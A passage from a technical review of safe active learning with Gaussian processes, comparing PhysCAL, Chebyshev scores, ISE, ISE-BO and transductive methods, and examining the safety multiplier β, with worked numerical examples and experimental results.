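| Candidate | Information | Expansion | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.45 | Score at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.585 | 0.48 |
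| B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.580 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.555 | 0.533 | 0.51 |

The learner queries A when w is below about 0.45 and B when it is above. It never queries C at any weight, although C offers more information than B and more expansion than A. In the language of optimisation, all three are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other candidate is at least as good on both scores and better on one. (The paper's definition has its inequalities reversed for scores that are to be maximised.)

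Lee and colleagues point out that for any w strictly between 0 and 1, the winner is Pareto optimal. C is also Pareto optimal, but no such w makes it win. *Adaptive weighted-sum method for bi-objective optimization* describes this as a known weakness of weighted sums, which miss the best compromises wherever the set of attainable scores curves inwards. A small change in w can therefore switch the learner from pure learning to pure expansion, with no compromise in between.

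Raising the exponent makes this worse. With p = 2, the switch from A to B moves to w = 0.52, where both score 0.64 and C scores 0.53. Squaring increases the advantage of a candidate that is very good in one respect, and as p grows, the learner comes closer to judging each candidate only by its better score.

*A note on weighted criteria methods for compromise solutions in multi-objective optimization* (1996) discusses generalised criteria that avoid the limitation of the linear sum. An exponent p helps if the learner applies it to each candidate's shortfalls from a perfect score of 1 and then minimises their weighted sum. With p = 2 and w = 0.4, this sum is 0.217 for C, 0.232 for B and 0.262 for A, so the learner chooses C.

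The complete procedure takes a budget of N queries and some initial measurements.

1. Fit the GPs for f and g.
2. Compute the strict and loose safe sets.
3. For every input in the strict set, compute and rescale the information and expansion scores.
4. Query the input with the highest combined score.
5. Add the measured values of f and g, and change w or the permitted risks if desired. Repeat until the budget runs out or the model is accurate enough.

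Lee and colleagues also prove that the combined score, before rescaling by the observed range, falls to zero as the number of measurements grows. They take this to mean that the learner has minimised the variance of f and fully expanded the safe region. Their proof relies on queries eventually filling the whole domain, but a learner that must avoid the failure region cannot query all of it. If the learner were confined to one of two separate safe regions, both scores would also fall to zero once it had learned f and g there, even though it had not reached the other region.

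### A simulation with a large failure region

The first experiment used an artificial function of two inputs, with a failure region covering about 28% of the domain. Each of the ten runs consisted of ten initial measurements spread evenly over the domain, then 20 queries. Lee and colleagues set the total permitted risk to 0.001 per run (α = 0.00005 per query) and used α⁺ = 0.01.

| | PhysCAL | Method of Schreiter and colleagues |
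|---|---|---|
| Unsafe queries per run, out of 20 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Runs without an unsafe query, out of 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean squared error for f | 0.0023 | 0.001 |

PhysCAL made far fewer unsafe queries than the older method, but its error was more than twice as large. The older method was more accurate because its safety model barely restricted it. It made 6.7 unsafe queries out of 20, slightly more than the 5.6 or so expected from choosing queries at random over the whole domain with no safety model. Lee and colleagues could not give it the same permitted risk as PhysCAL, because its classifier then left almost nothing to query. The results show that a regression model of g worked much better on these data than a classifier did, but they are weaker evidence for the value of the expansion term.

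The safety bound did not hold. Five of the ten runs produced an unsafe query, whereas a calibrated model would produce one in at most one run in a thousand. This is most likely because ten noisy measurements were too few to estimate the kernel parameters for g, a difficulty Schillinger also had with the fuel system.

Lee and colleagues provide better evidence about expansion by trying eleven values of its weight w, from 0 to 1. A low weight could improve accuracy but did not necessarily make the queries safer, because the learner had too little information about where the failure region was. A high weight sent more queries towards the limit, which led to more failures and a poorer model of f. The best choice was w = 0.4, which gave good accuracy and the fewest failures. Giving expansion some weight can therefore reduce failures, because measurements near the limit correct the safety model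 before the learner relies on it.

The initial measurements make both methods look safer than they were. Two or three of the ten fell in the failure region, so in an average run the starting design caused about five times as many failures as PhysCAL's queries did. These failures also gave the safety model a rough location for the failure region. An engineer with a fragile machine would have to start from a small seed instead. Because the initial measurements already covered the domain, the experiment hardly tested whether the expansion term can extend exploration outward from such a seed.

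*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of automated laboratories, argues that comparisons must distinguish between constraints known in advance, information learned from failures, and safety when the model is wrong. PhysCAL's unsafe queries reflect both what it learned from failures and how safe it is when its model is wrong, and a run that started without failures could have quite different results.

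### Shaping an aircraft fuselage

The second experiment concerned assembling aircraft from composite materials. Fuselage sections from different production batches do not match exactly at their rims, so ten hydraulic actuators push each section into shape before assembly. Engineers want a model that predicts the deformation from the ten forces, but excessive force can crack the material or separate its layers.

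The target function f was the deformation at one of 91 points around the rim. Lee and colleagues based the safety function g on the Tsai–Wu criterion, a standard formula that combines the stresses in a composite into one number and predicts failure when that number reaches 1. They applied a safety margin of 1.25, which lowered the limit to 1/1.25 = 0.8, so g was 0.8 minus the criterion's value. Queries above 0.8 counted as failures, including those between 0.8 and 1, where the formula predicts that the material will survive.

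All measurements came from a detailed computer simulation. Each of ten runs began with 20 space-filling measurements, and each method then chose 20 more from a pool of 400 candidates. The permitted risks for PhysCAL were α = 0.00005 and α⁺ = 0.1. The error is the mean absolute error, in microinches, on 100 safe test inputs.

| Method | Failures per run | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.4 | 5.38 |
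| Highest variance, no safety constraint | 4.1 | 2.24 |
| Averaged variance, no safety constraint | 3.8 | 2.05 |
| Method of Schreiter and colleagues (3 runs) | 1.0 | 2.30 |
| PhysCAL | 0.1 | 2.83 |

Only about 2% of random queries failed, so the failure region was small. Queries chosen by the two unconstrained criteria failed about ten times as often, because many of the inputs these criteria ranked as most informative were dangerous. PhysCAL avoided nearly all of these failures, but its error was 26% higher than that of the highest-variance rule and 38% higher than that of the averaged criterion. The highest-variance rule was more accurate than PhysCAL in all ten runs.

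The comparison with random choice is stronger evidence for PhysCAL's accuracy than for its safety. PhysCAL's average error was roughly half that of random choice, although random choice did better in two runs. In 200 queries, PhysCAL had one failure and random choice had four, too small a difference to rule out chance. Three of the runs also gave almost the same results as one another, both for PhysCAL (an error of 2.64 each time) and for each of the two unconstrained criteria, so the ten runs may contain fewer than ten independent trials.

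Schreiter and colleagues' method worked in only three of the ten runs. In the other seven, the initial measurements contained no failure, so its classifier had labels from only one class. The averages in the table therefore cover different runs. In the three runs that both methods completed, PhysCAL had one failure in total and an average error of 2.79, while the older method had three failures and an error of 2.30. The main advantage of PhysCAL in this experiment was that it could run when the initial measurements contained no failure.

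Lee and colleagues then raised the margin from 1.25 to 1.5, which lowered the permitted criterion value to about 0.66 and enlarged the failure region. PhysCAL averaged 0.5 failures and an error of 3.74, while random choice averaged 0.6 failures and an error of 5.16. The two unconstrained criteria averaged 8.3 and 7.9 failures. PhysCAL was still clearly more accurate than random choice but no longer noticeably safer. A stricter margin protects the hardware, because criterion values between 0.66 and 1 should not break it, but makes the learner's task harder.

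The best weight was higher here than in the simulation. Increasing w generally reduced the number of failures, though setting w to 1 raised it slightly, and neither extreme gave the best accuracy. Lee and colleagues suggest that a small failure region makes bolder expansion acceptable. They add that if f and g are correlated, measurements made for expansion also improve the model of f. Both explanations are plausible, but to use them an engineer would have to know the size of the failure region or the correlation before the campaign. Comparing the weights took many complete campaigns on a simulator, so someone with one real fuselage has to choose w without such a comparison.

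The journal version, *Failure-Averse Active Learning for Physics-Constrained Systems* (2022), recommends the method mainly for real systems whose failure conditions nobody has investigated thoroughly. A space-filling start is most dangerous for such systems. PhysCAL's scores do not depend on that kind of start, and an engineer could begin from a safe seed instead, but these experiments do not show how well that would work.

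### Scores that favour feasible designs

Engineers who explore designs on a simulator face a related problem. A design is feasible if it meets all the requirements, and simulating an infeasible one uses up only computing time. Many acquisition functions for this task concentrate on the boundary between feasible and infeasible designs. *Active learning of constraint boundaries using expected magnitude of incorrectness* (Beachy and Grandhi, 2026) presents a recent example and applies it to the lift of a hypersonic vehicle's wing. Concentrating on the boundary can locate it well, but it leaves engineers with few good designs to develop further.

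Nikova, Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Trade-Offs in Bayesian Active Learning for Feasible Region Identification*, published in 2025, therefore studied scores that favour the interior of the feasible region. They give each candidate two objectives, its probability of being feasible and the variance of the model there. An existing score simply multiplies the two. Their new scores look at each candidate's shortfalls from a perfect value of 1 on both objectives and choose the candidate whose larger weighted shortfall is smallest:

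$$\min_x\ \max\big(w_1\,(1-F(x)),\ w_2\,(1-V(x))\big)$$

F is the probability of feasibility and V is the variance rescaled to between 0 and 1. The full version adds a very small multiple of the summed shortfalls to break ties, and a variant divides by the weights instead of multiplying by them. Mathematicians call this a Chebyshev score, and it can reach compromises that a weighted sum cannot. With equal weights on information and expansion, the larger weighted shortfall is 0.40 for candidate A, 0.30 for B and 0.275 for C, so the rule selects C.

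Nikova and colleagues prepare an evenly spread set of weights and draw a new pair for each query. The learner therefore alternates between designs that are likely to be feasible and uncertain ones, and nobody has to find a single best weight.

They compared these scores on five engineering problems and a test of a car's automatic emergency brakes, with ten runs each. In the brake test, a car approaches a vehicle reversing out of a parking space, and a combination of speeds is feasible if no collision occurs. The last three columns give the average number of feasible designs among the queries. The boundary score is a form of Ranjan's criterion, from which PhysCAL's expansion score derives.

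| Problem | Feasible share of the domain | Queries | Boundary score | Product | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantilever beam | 9.4% | 20 | 5.0 | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| Chemical process | 0.28% | 20 | 1.3 | 15.5 | 7.5 |
| Beam with five constraints | 11.0% | 20 | 1.7 | 12.3 | 12.7 |
| Spring | 33.7% | 30 | 13.2 | 26.4 | 19.1 |
| Speed reducer | 56.5% | 70 | 40.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |
| Emergency brakes | 43.8% | 100 | 40.9 | 68.2 | 54.0 |

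The product found the most feasible designs on five of the six problems, and the Chebyshev score was second on those five. On the chemical process, fewer than three designs in a thousand are feasible, but more than three quarters of the designs the product chose were feasible. Boundary scores did much worse, as expected, because about half the designs near a boundary are infeasible. PhysCAL can use a boundary score safely only because the strict set removes the risky candidates first.

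Favouring feasible designs can make the model less accurate. On the spring problem, the product identified the feasible region less well than a rule based on variance alone, and the Chebyshev scores ended at about the same level. With a different, entropy-based boundary score, the model learned the constraints of the speed reducer very well, but only 16.1 of the 70 designs were feasible. Nikova and colleagues tried a rule that maximised only the probability of feasibility. It tended to pick designs next to known feasible ones and often found only a small part of the feasible region.

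None of these scores is safe in the sense of safe active learning. With the product score, nearly a third of the brake tests still ended in a simulated collision. The braking problem had two separate feasible regions and a safety value that jumped at the boundary, and the GPs did not model it well even after 100 queries. For use on hardware, an engineer could keep PhysCAL's strict set and replace its weighted sum with a Chebyshev score. This would change how the learner ranks the permitted inputs without changing which inputs are permitted.

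The choice of weights also matters when the aim is to estimate a structure's probability of failure. Moran and Morato (2025), in *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning...*, found the Pareto-optimal candidates for two objectives, high uncertainty and closeness to the estimated failure boundary, and compared rules for choosing among them. Rules that kept a fixed compromise between the objectives worked well on some test functions and poorly on others. Rules that adapted during the run, for example by gradually shifting from uncertain inputs to inputs near the boundary, met every accuracy target within the budget. PhysCAL also allows w to change between queries, but Lee and colleagues compared only fixed values. Moran and Morato's schedule would not transfer directly to PhysCAL, because they sampled a simulator and could query inputs beyond the boundary without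 causing a real failure.

A failed synthesis in a chemistry laboratory wastes materials and time but seldom damages anything, so failures there are more serious than in a simulator and less serious than on a fragile machine. *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of searching for the best material or molecule when some attempts fail for unknown reasons. A failed attempt is labeled as a failure but gives no measurement of f. Its methods use a classifier to predict feasibility, and either weight the score by that prediction or exclude candidates predicted to fail. A simpler strategy ignores feasibility and assigns each failed attempt the worst value seen so far.

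Strategies that weighed how promising a candidate looked against its risk of failure produced more valid experiments, on average, than simple strategies and found the best candidates at least as fast. When infeasible regions were small, the simple strategies could do about as well. Expansion terms may likewise add little when few inputs are unsafe, since the learner then has little need to map the safety limit. PhysCAL's results weakly support this, because random queries on the fuselage were rarely unsafe.

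*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) recommends that laboratories remove known hazards, such as unsafe temperatures, from the search before scoring any candidates. For uncertain requirements, such as whether a film will stick to its base, they can multiply the score by the probability of success or discard candidates whose probability is below a threshold. Multiplying the probabilities for several requirements assumes that the requirements are independent, which may be wrong if one cause, such as excess heat, makes several fail together.

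All these methods also depend on correct labels. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* warns that a missing or degraded measurement after a failed preparation does not prove that the design is infeasible. If a robot drops a sample and the software records the design as infeasible, the model learns a false boundary. A safe learner would then avoid inputs near that design and might never collect the data that would correct the error.

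## Scoring a safe query by what it reveals elsewhere (2022 to 2025)

PhysCAL needs a weight because it scores learning and expansion separately. Some methods published since 2022 have no separate expansion score. They still query only inside the estimated safe set, but they judge each query by how much it would reveal about other inputs, including those still outside that set.

### The most uncertain safe input may reveal little

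Suppose the domain runs from −3 to 3, and g has a prior mean of zero and a squared-exponential kernel with s = ℓ = 1. The learner has two noise-free measurements, g(−2) = 4 and g(0) = 2. With β = 2, the estimated safe set runs from −3 to 0.71. The input 1.2 lies outside this set, and its predicted probability of being safe is 0.80. The table compares two permitted queries. Its last column assumes that the measurement equals the predicted mean.

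| Query | σ_g at the query | Share of the variance of g at 1.2 that it removes | Right-hand end of the safe set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.79 | 0.2% | 0.71 |
| 0.71 | 0.62 | 86% | 1.24 |

The highest-variance rule queries −3, where g is least certain. But the domain ends there, so the learner has nothing left to certify on that side, and −3 is too far from 1.2 to reveal anything about it. A query at 0.71 enlarges the safe set by about half a length scale. SafeOpt's expander test would also reject −3, but it does not measure how much each expander would reveal.

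The input −3 may still be a good query for learning f. If f has the same kernel and the learner has measured it at the same two inputs, the learner is also least certain about f at −3.

### A yes-or-no question about a distant input

Bottero, Luis and colleagues introduced ISE in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022). ISE directly measures how much an observation at a safe input x would reveal about whether another input z is safe. Each round has four steps.

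1. Fit the GP for g and compute the estimated safe set.
2. For a safe x and any z in the domain, compute the expected fall in uncertainty about whether g(z) is at least 0.
3. Search over x and z together for the pair with the largest fall.
4. Measure g at the x of that pair, and return to step 1.

The uncertainty about z is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable. If p is the probability that z is unsafe, the entropy in bits is

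$$H(z) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),\qquad p=\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu_g(z)}{\sigma_g(z)}\right)$$

This equals 1 when z is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and falls towards 0 as the predicted probability that z is safe approaches 0 or 1. A large σ_g alone doesn't make it high, because an input with a large σ_g is still almost certainly safe if its predicted g is far enough above zero.

To find the expected fall, the learner has to average the new entropy over every result that a measurement at x could give. That average has no closed form, so Bottero and colleagues replace the entropy with a bell-shaped curve that matches it closely. With r = μ_g(z)/σ_g(z),

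$$H(z)\approx e^{-c_1r^2},\qquad c_1=\frac{1}{\pi\ln 2}\approx 0.46$$

At r = 1 the exact entropy is 0.631 and the approximation gives 0.632. At r = 2 they are 0.157 and 0.159. The average then has an exact solution, and the information gain is

$$I(x,z)=e^{-c_1r^2}-\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{1+c_2q}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{c_1r^2}{1+c_2q}\right),\qquad q=\rho^2(x,z)\,\frac{\sigma_g^2(x)}{\sigma_g^2(x)+\tau^2}$$

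where ρ(x, z) is the correlation between g(x) and g(z) given the data so far, and c₂ = 2c₁ − 1 ≈ −0.08. The quantity q is the share of the variance at z that the measurement would remove. If q is 0, the gain is 0. If q is 1, the measurement settles the question and the gain equals the whole entropy.

In the example, the gain from measuring at 0.71 depends on z as follows:

| z | Entropy before (bits) | Share of variance removed | Information gain (bits) |
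|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 99.5% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.52 | 95% | 0.41 |
| 1.2 | 0.71 | 86% | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 65% | 0.35 |

Just beyond the edge, the model already gives inputs a fairly high probability of being safe, so there is little left to learn. Much further away, the measurement removes too little variance. The gain is highest near 1.2, at 0.44 bits. A query at −3 gains at most 0.02 bits, about the safety of −3 itself, so ISE queries 0.71.

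The score also depends on the noise at x, unlike the rankings used by SafeOpt and StageOpt. Suppose two safe inputs both have σ_g² = 0.5 and the same correlation with z, but the noise variance is 0.05 at one and 0.5 at the other. The fraction in the formula for q is then 0.91 at the quieter input and 0.50 at the noisier one, so ISE ranks the quieter one higher, while a rule based on σ_g alone would rank them equally.

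ISE needs no Lipschitz constant. It also needs no grid, because it can search for the best pair by following the gradient from several starting points. But this search has twice as many dimensions as the domain and can stop at a local maximum. For high-dimensional problems, Bottero and colleagues search along randomly chosen lines instead.

They considered averaging the gain over all z, but the integral has no closed form, so they take the maximum instead. They argue that a query with a high maximum will usually have a high average too, because the functions involved are smooth. However, like SafeOpt's expander test, ISE does not score a query higher for opening up a larger area.

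### What the theorems add

In 2022, Bottero and colleagues proved that if the estimated safe set stops growing, the variance of g inside it eventually falls below any chosen level. This holds because z ranges over the whole domain, so once little remains to be learned outside the set, the most informative pairs lie inside it. ISE therefore cannot indefinitely leave uncertain any part of the set where learning more might allow further expansion. The theorem does not establish how far the set will grow.

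In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) show that on a finite grid, with probability at least 1 − δ, ISE eventually certifies every input in a reachable safe region. Their definition of this region doesn't use a Lipschitz constant. The region starts from the seed and grows in steps. Each step assumes that g has been learned to within ε at all the inputs certified so far, and adds the inputs that every GP with valid confidence intervals would then certify.

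The bound on the number of queries is the number of truly safe grid points multiplied by a factor N_ε, which allows for the worst case, where the safe set grows by one point at a time. With a prior variance of 1, β = 2, ε = 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.05, the paper's general limit on the size of the predicted mean makes N_ε larger than 10⁶⁰, so the bound, like SafeOpt's, is too large to help plan a campaign.

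### How well ISE expands the safe set

The first test used 100 random functions of two inputs, drawn from the same GP that the learner used as its model, with 100 queries per function. ISE certified at least as much of the domain as StageOpt with any of the Lipschitz constants tried, and StageOpt's results depended heavily on that constant. But ISE did only about as well as the version of the expander test that Berkenkamp and colleagues had introduced for quadrotors, which doesn't use a Lipschitz constant. ISE's advantage here was mainly that it had one less constant to set.

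The one-dimensional function g(x) = e^(−x) + 0.05 illustrates how a poor choice of the constant L can hinder StageOpt. The function is large on the left and approaches the safety limit on the right without reaching it. If L is too high, StageOpt soon runs out of expanders on the right. If L is too low, it treats nearly every input as an expander and spends queries on the left, where they cannot enlarge the safe set. ISE kept querying near the right-hand edge.

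On a simulated cart that balances a pole, with three controller gains as inputs, ISE and StageOpt expanded their safe sets at about the same rate over 100 runs, and both certified the whole safe region. On the cart, 5.5% of ISE's queries and 5.0% of StageOpt's were unsafe, compared with between one and five in 10,000 for each method on the random functions. All the experiments used β = 2, which permits a 2.3% risk per query if the GP is calibrated, so the failure rate on the cart was more than twice the permitted risk. Changing the score could not correct this, because both methods used the same kind of safe set.

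ISE had a clearer advantage when the noise varied. Bottero and colleagues ran tests in nine and ten dimensions with the noise variance ten times larger in one half of the domain. On average over 70 runs, ISE expanded further from the seed and reached better inputs than the StageOpt-style methods, which kept sampling in the noisy half.

### Adding a search for the maximum

ISE learns only about g. In the 2024 paper, Bottero and colleagues extended it to safe optimisation as ISE-BO, which computes two information gains for each safe input. One is the ISE score, and the other is the expected information about the largest value of f in the safe region, a score known as max-value entropy search. ISE-BO queries the input with the highest value on either score:

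$$x_{n+1}=\arg\max_{x\in S_n}\ \max\big(I_{\text{safety}}(x),\ I_{\text{maximum}}(x)\big)$$

Both scores are amounts of information, so the formula contains no weight. Over 50 random functions, ISE-BO found the safe optimum about as quickly as SafeOpt. When f and g were separate functions, max-value entropy search confined to the safe set and used without the ISE score did badly, because it did not favor edges of the set where f was poor. When f and g were the same function, it did about as well as ISE-BO, because the edges were often promising places to look for the maximum.

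ISE-BO did better than SafeOpt on a one-dimensional function in which a long stretch barely above the safety limit separated the seed from the best input. ISE-BO measured this stretch precisely enough to cross it. SafeOpt took longer when its Lipschitz constant was too high or too low. On a simulated pendulum driven by a rotating arm, the two methods performed about equally.

Using the same unit for both quantities does not guarantee a sensible balance between them. Bottero and colleagues note that the comparison works best when f and g have the same scale. A more basic asymmetry is that the answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most one bit of information, while a precise measurement of f can provide several.

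This matters if an active learner uses the formula but replaces the information about the maximum with the information about f at x, which is ½ log₂(1 + σ_f²(x)/τ²). Suppose that in the two-measurement example f has the same kernel as g and its noise variance τ² is 0.01. A query at −3 would then score 3.0 bits for f, while the best query for expansion scores 0.44. The learner would not choose a query for expansion until σ_f² had fallen below about 0.008 everywhere in the safe set. A noisier sensor for f would make it expand sooner, so the sensor's noise level would set the balance between learning f and expanding the safe set, for which the formula has no explicit weight.

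### Sample space and target space

*Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) separates two sets that ordinary active learning treats as one. The sample space S contains the inputs the learner may query, and the target space A contains the inputs where its predictions should be good. In safe active learning, S is the estimated safe set, and A can include inputs outside it. PhysCAL had already done something similar by choosing queries from its strict set and scoring them by how much they reduced variance over its loose set.

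Hübotter and colleagues study two rules for choosing x in S. The entropy rule minimises the joint entropy of the function's values over A after the measurement. The variance rule minimises the sum of their variances:

$$x_{n+1}=\arg\min_{x\in S}\ \sum_{x'\in A}\sigma_n^2(x'\mid x)$$

This is the averaged criterion from ordinary active learning, with A in place of the whole domain. The entropy rule accounts for correlations among the targets, whereas the variance rule adds up their individual variances.

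Choosing A determines how much the learner expands. Here are the queries that each rule makes in the two-measurement example, with the same very small noise everywhere:

| Target space | Entropy rule | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| The estimated safe set, −3 to 0.71 | −3 | about −1.3 |
| The single uncertified input 1.2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The whole domain, −3 to 3 | −3 | 0.71 |

The last row matters most to a learner that must predict f everywhere, because its target space includes every input it may query. Hübotter and colleagues prove that with equal noise, the entropy rule becomes the highest-variance rule in this case. Once the value at x is among the targets, the other targets add no information about a measurement at x, so the score depends only on the variance there. Adding the uncertified inputs to the target space therefore doesn't change which input the learner picks, and it still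 follows the 2015 criterion.

The variance rule counts the reduction in variance at every target, so a query at 0.71 gets credit for the large uncertain area to its right. It is the more useful of the two for learning f and expanding the safe set at the same time. Unlike ISE and SafeOpt, it also scores a query higher for informing a larger area. But if the learner applies the rule to f alone, a query gets no credit for certifying new inputs unless f and g are correlated or the same inputs happen to be informative about both.

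### Uncertainty that no safe query can remove

Some uncertainty outside S would remain even if the learner knew the function perfectly inside it. Hübotter and colleagues call this the irreducible uncertainty:

$$\eta_S^2(x)=\mathrm{Var}\big(g(x)\mid \text{exact values of } g \text{ on all of } S\big)$$

It is zero for every x in S. The main theorem bounds the variance at any target after n queries:

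$$\sigma_n^2(x)\ \le\ \eta_S^2(x)+C\,\frac{\gamma_{A,S}(n)}{\sqrt n}$$

Here γ_{A,S}(n) is the most information that n measurements in S could give about A. For common smooth kernels, γ_{A,S}(n) grows slowly enough that the last term shrinks to zero. A smaller target space can make γ much smaller, which is the mathematical reason to direct queries at a target.

The irreducible part is clearest for a rough function. With the kernel e^(−|x−x′|) in one dimension, only the value at the edge of a safe interval helps to predict g beyond it. At a distance d from the edge, η² = 1 − e^(−2d), so half a length scale away, 63% of the prior variance remains however well the learner knows g inside the interval. If g is 2 at the edge and β = 2, the learner can certify inputs only up to d = ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35. To go further, it has to query some of the newly certified inputs, which enlarges S and lowers η² for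 the inputs outside.

With a squared-exponential kernel, the division is less sharp. Knowing such a function exactly on any interval would determine it everywhere, so η² would be zero. The theorem avoids this by assuming that S is finite. The constant in its proof grows as the grid becomes finer, because neighbouring points become almost perfectly correlated. With any realistic number of queries, noise keeps the variance high at distant inputs.

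The theorem also assumes diminishing returns, meaning that a measurement is never worth more after other measurements than before them. Hübotter and colleagues give a counterexample in which the target is whether two coin tosses differ. Looking at either coin alone reveals nothing about the target, but looking at both reveals whether they differ. A rule that plans only one query ahead therefore assigns no value to looking at the first coin. They extend the analysis to cases where the assumption holds only approximately.

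### Tests against SafeOpt and ISE

For safe optimisation, Hübotter and colleagues target every input that could still be the best safe one. These are the inputs where the upper bound of g is at least zero and the upper bound of f is at least as high as the best lower bound of f in the safe set. The targets include inputs both inside and outside the safe set, so the learner expands the set only towards places where the maximum might be.

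They compared both rules with several versions of SafeOpt and with ISE on three problems. For each method, they measured the gap between the best safe value and the value at the input it would recommend.

| Problem | Runs | What makes it difficult | Methods that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input, with f and g the same function | 10 | The best input lies far from the seed | SafeOpt, even with the true Lipschitz constant; the version without one, which expanded too little |
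| Two inputs, with a round safe region | 10 | Only one direction leads to the best input | ISE, which expanded in all directions |
| Simulated quadcopter, four controller gains | 25 | Disturbances differ from run to run | SafeOpt, even with the true Lipschitz constant |

The entropy and variance rules matched or beat the other methods on all three problems, and the variance rule was generally slightly better. Hübotter and colleagues suggest that this is because certification depends on the variance at each separate input, which the variance rule reduces directly. In an additional comparison, ISE-BO beat neither rule on any problem and did poorly on the one-dimensional problem.

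The quadcopter had to fly to a point two metres above the ground within three seconds, without dropping below half a metre. It never broke this limit under either selection rule. With an optimiser that weights its score by the probability of safety, it broke the limit an average of 1.6 times in the first 50 queries. But the experiment used β = 10, a far stricter test than usual, so we can infer little about the selection rules themselves from the lack of violations.

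A separate demonstration had three safe areas separated by unsafe gaps, and one of the safe areas was unknown at the start. With the uncertified but possibly safe inputs as targets, the entropy rule found the missing area, and SafeOpt did not. A Lipschitz constant can never certify the far side of an unsafe gap, because it would have to certify everything in between as well. The entropy rule's success depended on a periodic kernel, which, unlike an ordinary squared-exponential kernel, encodes the assumption that distant peaks resemble one another.

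### Does pure expansion waste queries?

Hübotter and colleagues object that ISE ignores f and therefore expands the safe set in directions that cannot contain the maximum. Bottero and colleagues accept that certifying the whole reachable region first can waste queries, so ISE-BO searches for the maximum while expanding the safe set. Hübotter and colleagues reply that ISE-BO still expands in every direction because its safety score ignores f.

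Most of this objection disappears for a learner that must predict f everywhere, since it needs the whole safe region anyway. The remaining problem is that ISE does not learn f. If f varies ten times as fast as g, a measurement at the edge of the safe set gives information about f only within a small fraction of g's length scale, and ISE may leave the interior almost unmeasured. An active learner therefore still needs a score for f and a way to decide how much weight to give it.

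### What the user still has to choose

Bottero and colleagues wrote in 2022 that ISE needs no additional hyperparameters. In 2024 they wrote that ISE-BO needs no additional "explicit" ones, which is more accurate. These methods need neither a Lipschitz constant nor PhysCAL's weight w, but the user still chooses the kernel and β. With the rules of Hübotter and colleagues, the user also chooses the target space.

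The choice of target space can serve the same purpose as a weight. Hübotter and colleagues tried a variant that weights each possible maximiser by its probability of being the best safe input. It converged faster than the unweighted set on the two-dimensional problem and more slowly where expansion was difficult. An engineer with a new machine would have to guess which kind of problem it is. To favour expansion, a learner can also add uncertified inputs to the target space of the variance rule, or give them more weight. This is still a trade-off parameter, but it is easier to interpret than w, because an engineer can often say at which speeds and loads the model has to be accurate.

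The choice of β probably matters more than the choice of score, because β affects which inputs are certified safe and the score only ranks those inputs. In the one-observation example with g(0) = 2, the certified radius shrinks from 0.83 to 0.20 length scales when β rises from 2, the value used in the ISE tests, to 10, the value used in the quadcopter test.

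## When the safety guarantee holds and when it fails (2021 to 2026)

Raising β makes the safety test stricter, but the guarantee for a given β depends on what the proof assumes about g. Some proofs assume that g is a random draw from the GP prior, while others assume that g is a fixed function whose norm, the kernel's measure of size and irregularity, is at most a known number B.

### Random functions and fixed functions

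Suppose a factory makes many engines whose safety functions vary exactly as the GP prior describes. Of all the queries that only just pass the test at β = 2, 2.3% would be unsafe. This is an average over engines, and the share might be much higher for an engine with an unusually steep safety function.

For a fixed function, only the measurement noise is random. A guarantee with δ = 0.01 means that if the engineer repeated the whole campaign many times on the same engine, at most 1% of the campaigns would include an unsafe query. This must hold for every function with a norm of at most B.

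The one-observation example shows how much stricter that is. After the noise-free measurement g(0) = 2, the test at β = 2 certifies inputs up to 0.83. If g is drawn from the prior, the input 0.83 has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. But if g is a fixed function with norm 10, its value there could be as low as −5.5. The whole certified interval is guaranteed to be safe only if the norm of g is at most 2.83.

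Neither guarantee implies the other. A function drawn from a squared-exponential GP has an infinite norm with probability one, so no bound based on B applies to it. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a review, notes that norm-based bounds become less effective as the kernel becomes smoother, but still recommends them over Bayesian bounds for applications that need robust safety.

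### The multiplier for a fixed function

The multiplier that Fiedler and colleagues recommend for a fixed function comes from Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis:

$$\beta_n = B+\frac{R}{\tau}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I+\tau^{-2}K\right)+2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

(Their printed version omits a square root on the determinant, but the algebra that follows it is right.)

The term B accounts for what the learner has not measured. Even with exact data, a function of norm B can differ from the GP's mean by up to Bσ_g. The other term accounts for noise. The real noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R, and τ is the noise level set in the GP. If τ is too low, the ratio R/τ raises β to compensate.

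The determinant grows with each measurement, and it grows faster when the inputs are far apart. With R and τ both 0.1, a prior variance of 1 and δ = 0.01, the noise term is 3.7 after one measurement. Twenty measurements at the same input raise it to 4.1, and twenty at widely separated inputs raise it to 10.1.

These values are far below the multiplier of more than 300 in SafeOpt's original theorem, but they are still large. If the single measurement g(0) = 2 has noise of 0.1, setting β = 2 certifies inputs within a radius of 0.82. With B = 3, the formula gives β = 6.7 and the radius shrinks to 0.27. With B = 10, it shrinks to 0.10.

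### Why β must hold everywhere at once

For a fixed function, β has to be large enough for the bounds to hold at every input and in every round at once. The learner scans all inputs and queries one that passes, so it tends to find the places where noise makes the model overestimate safety. Suppose 50 settings are slightly unsafe, and noise gives each an independent 2.3% chance of appearing safe. Any one of them picked in advance would pass in 2.3% of campaigns, but at least one of the 50 would pass in 68%. Each round's new measurements add more chances for error. SafeOpt also keeps the tightest bounds it has found, so a setting wrongly certified as safe stays certified.

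The safety threshold in *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* describes an input drawn independently of the data, so the earlier warning about chosen queries applies to this kind of selection. The warning matters when the function is fixed or the prior is wrong, but not when the function is truly drawn from the prior.

### Tests with β fixed at 2

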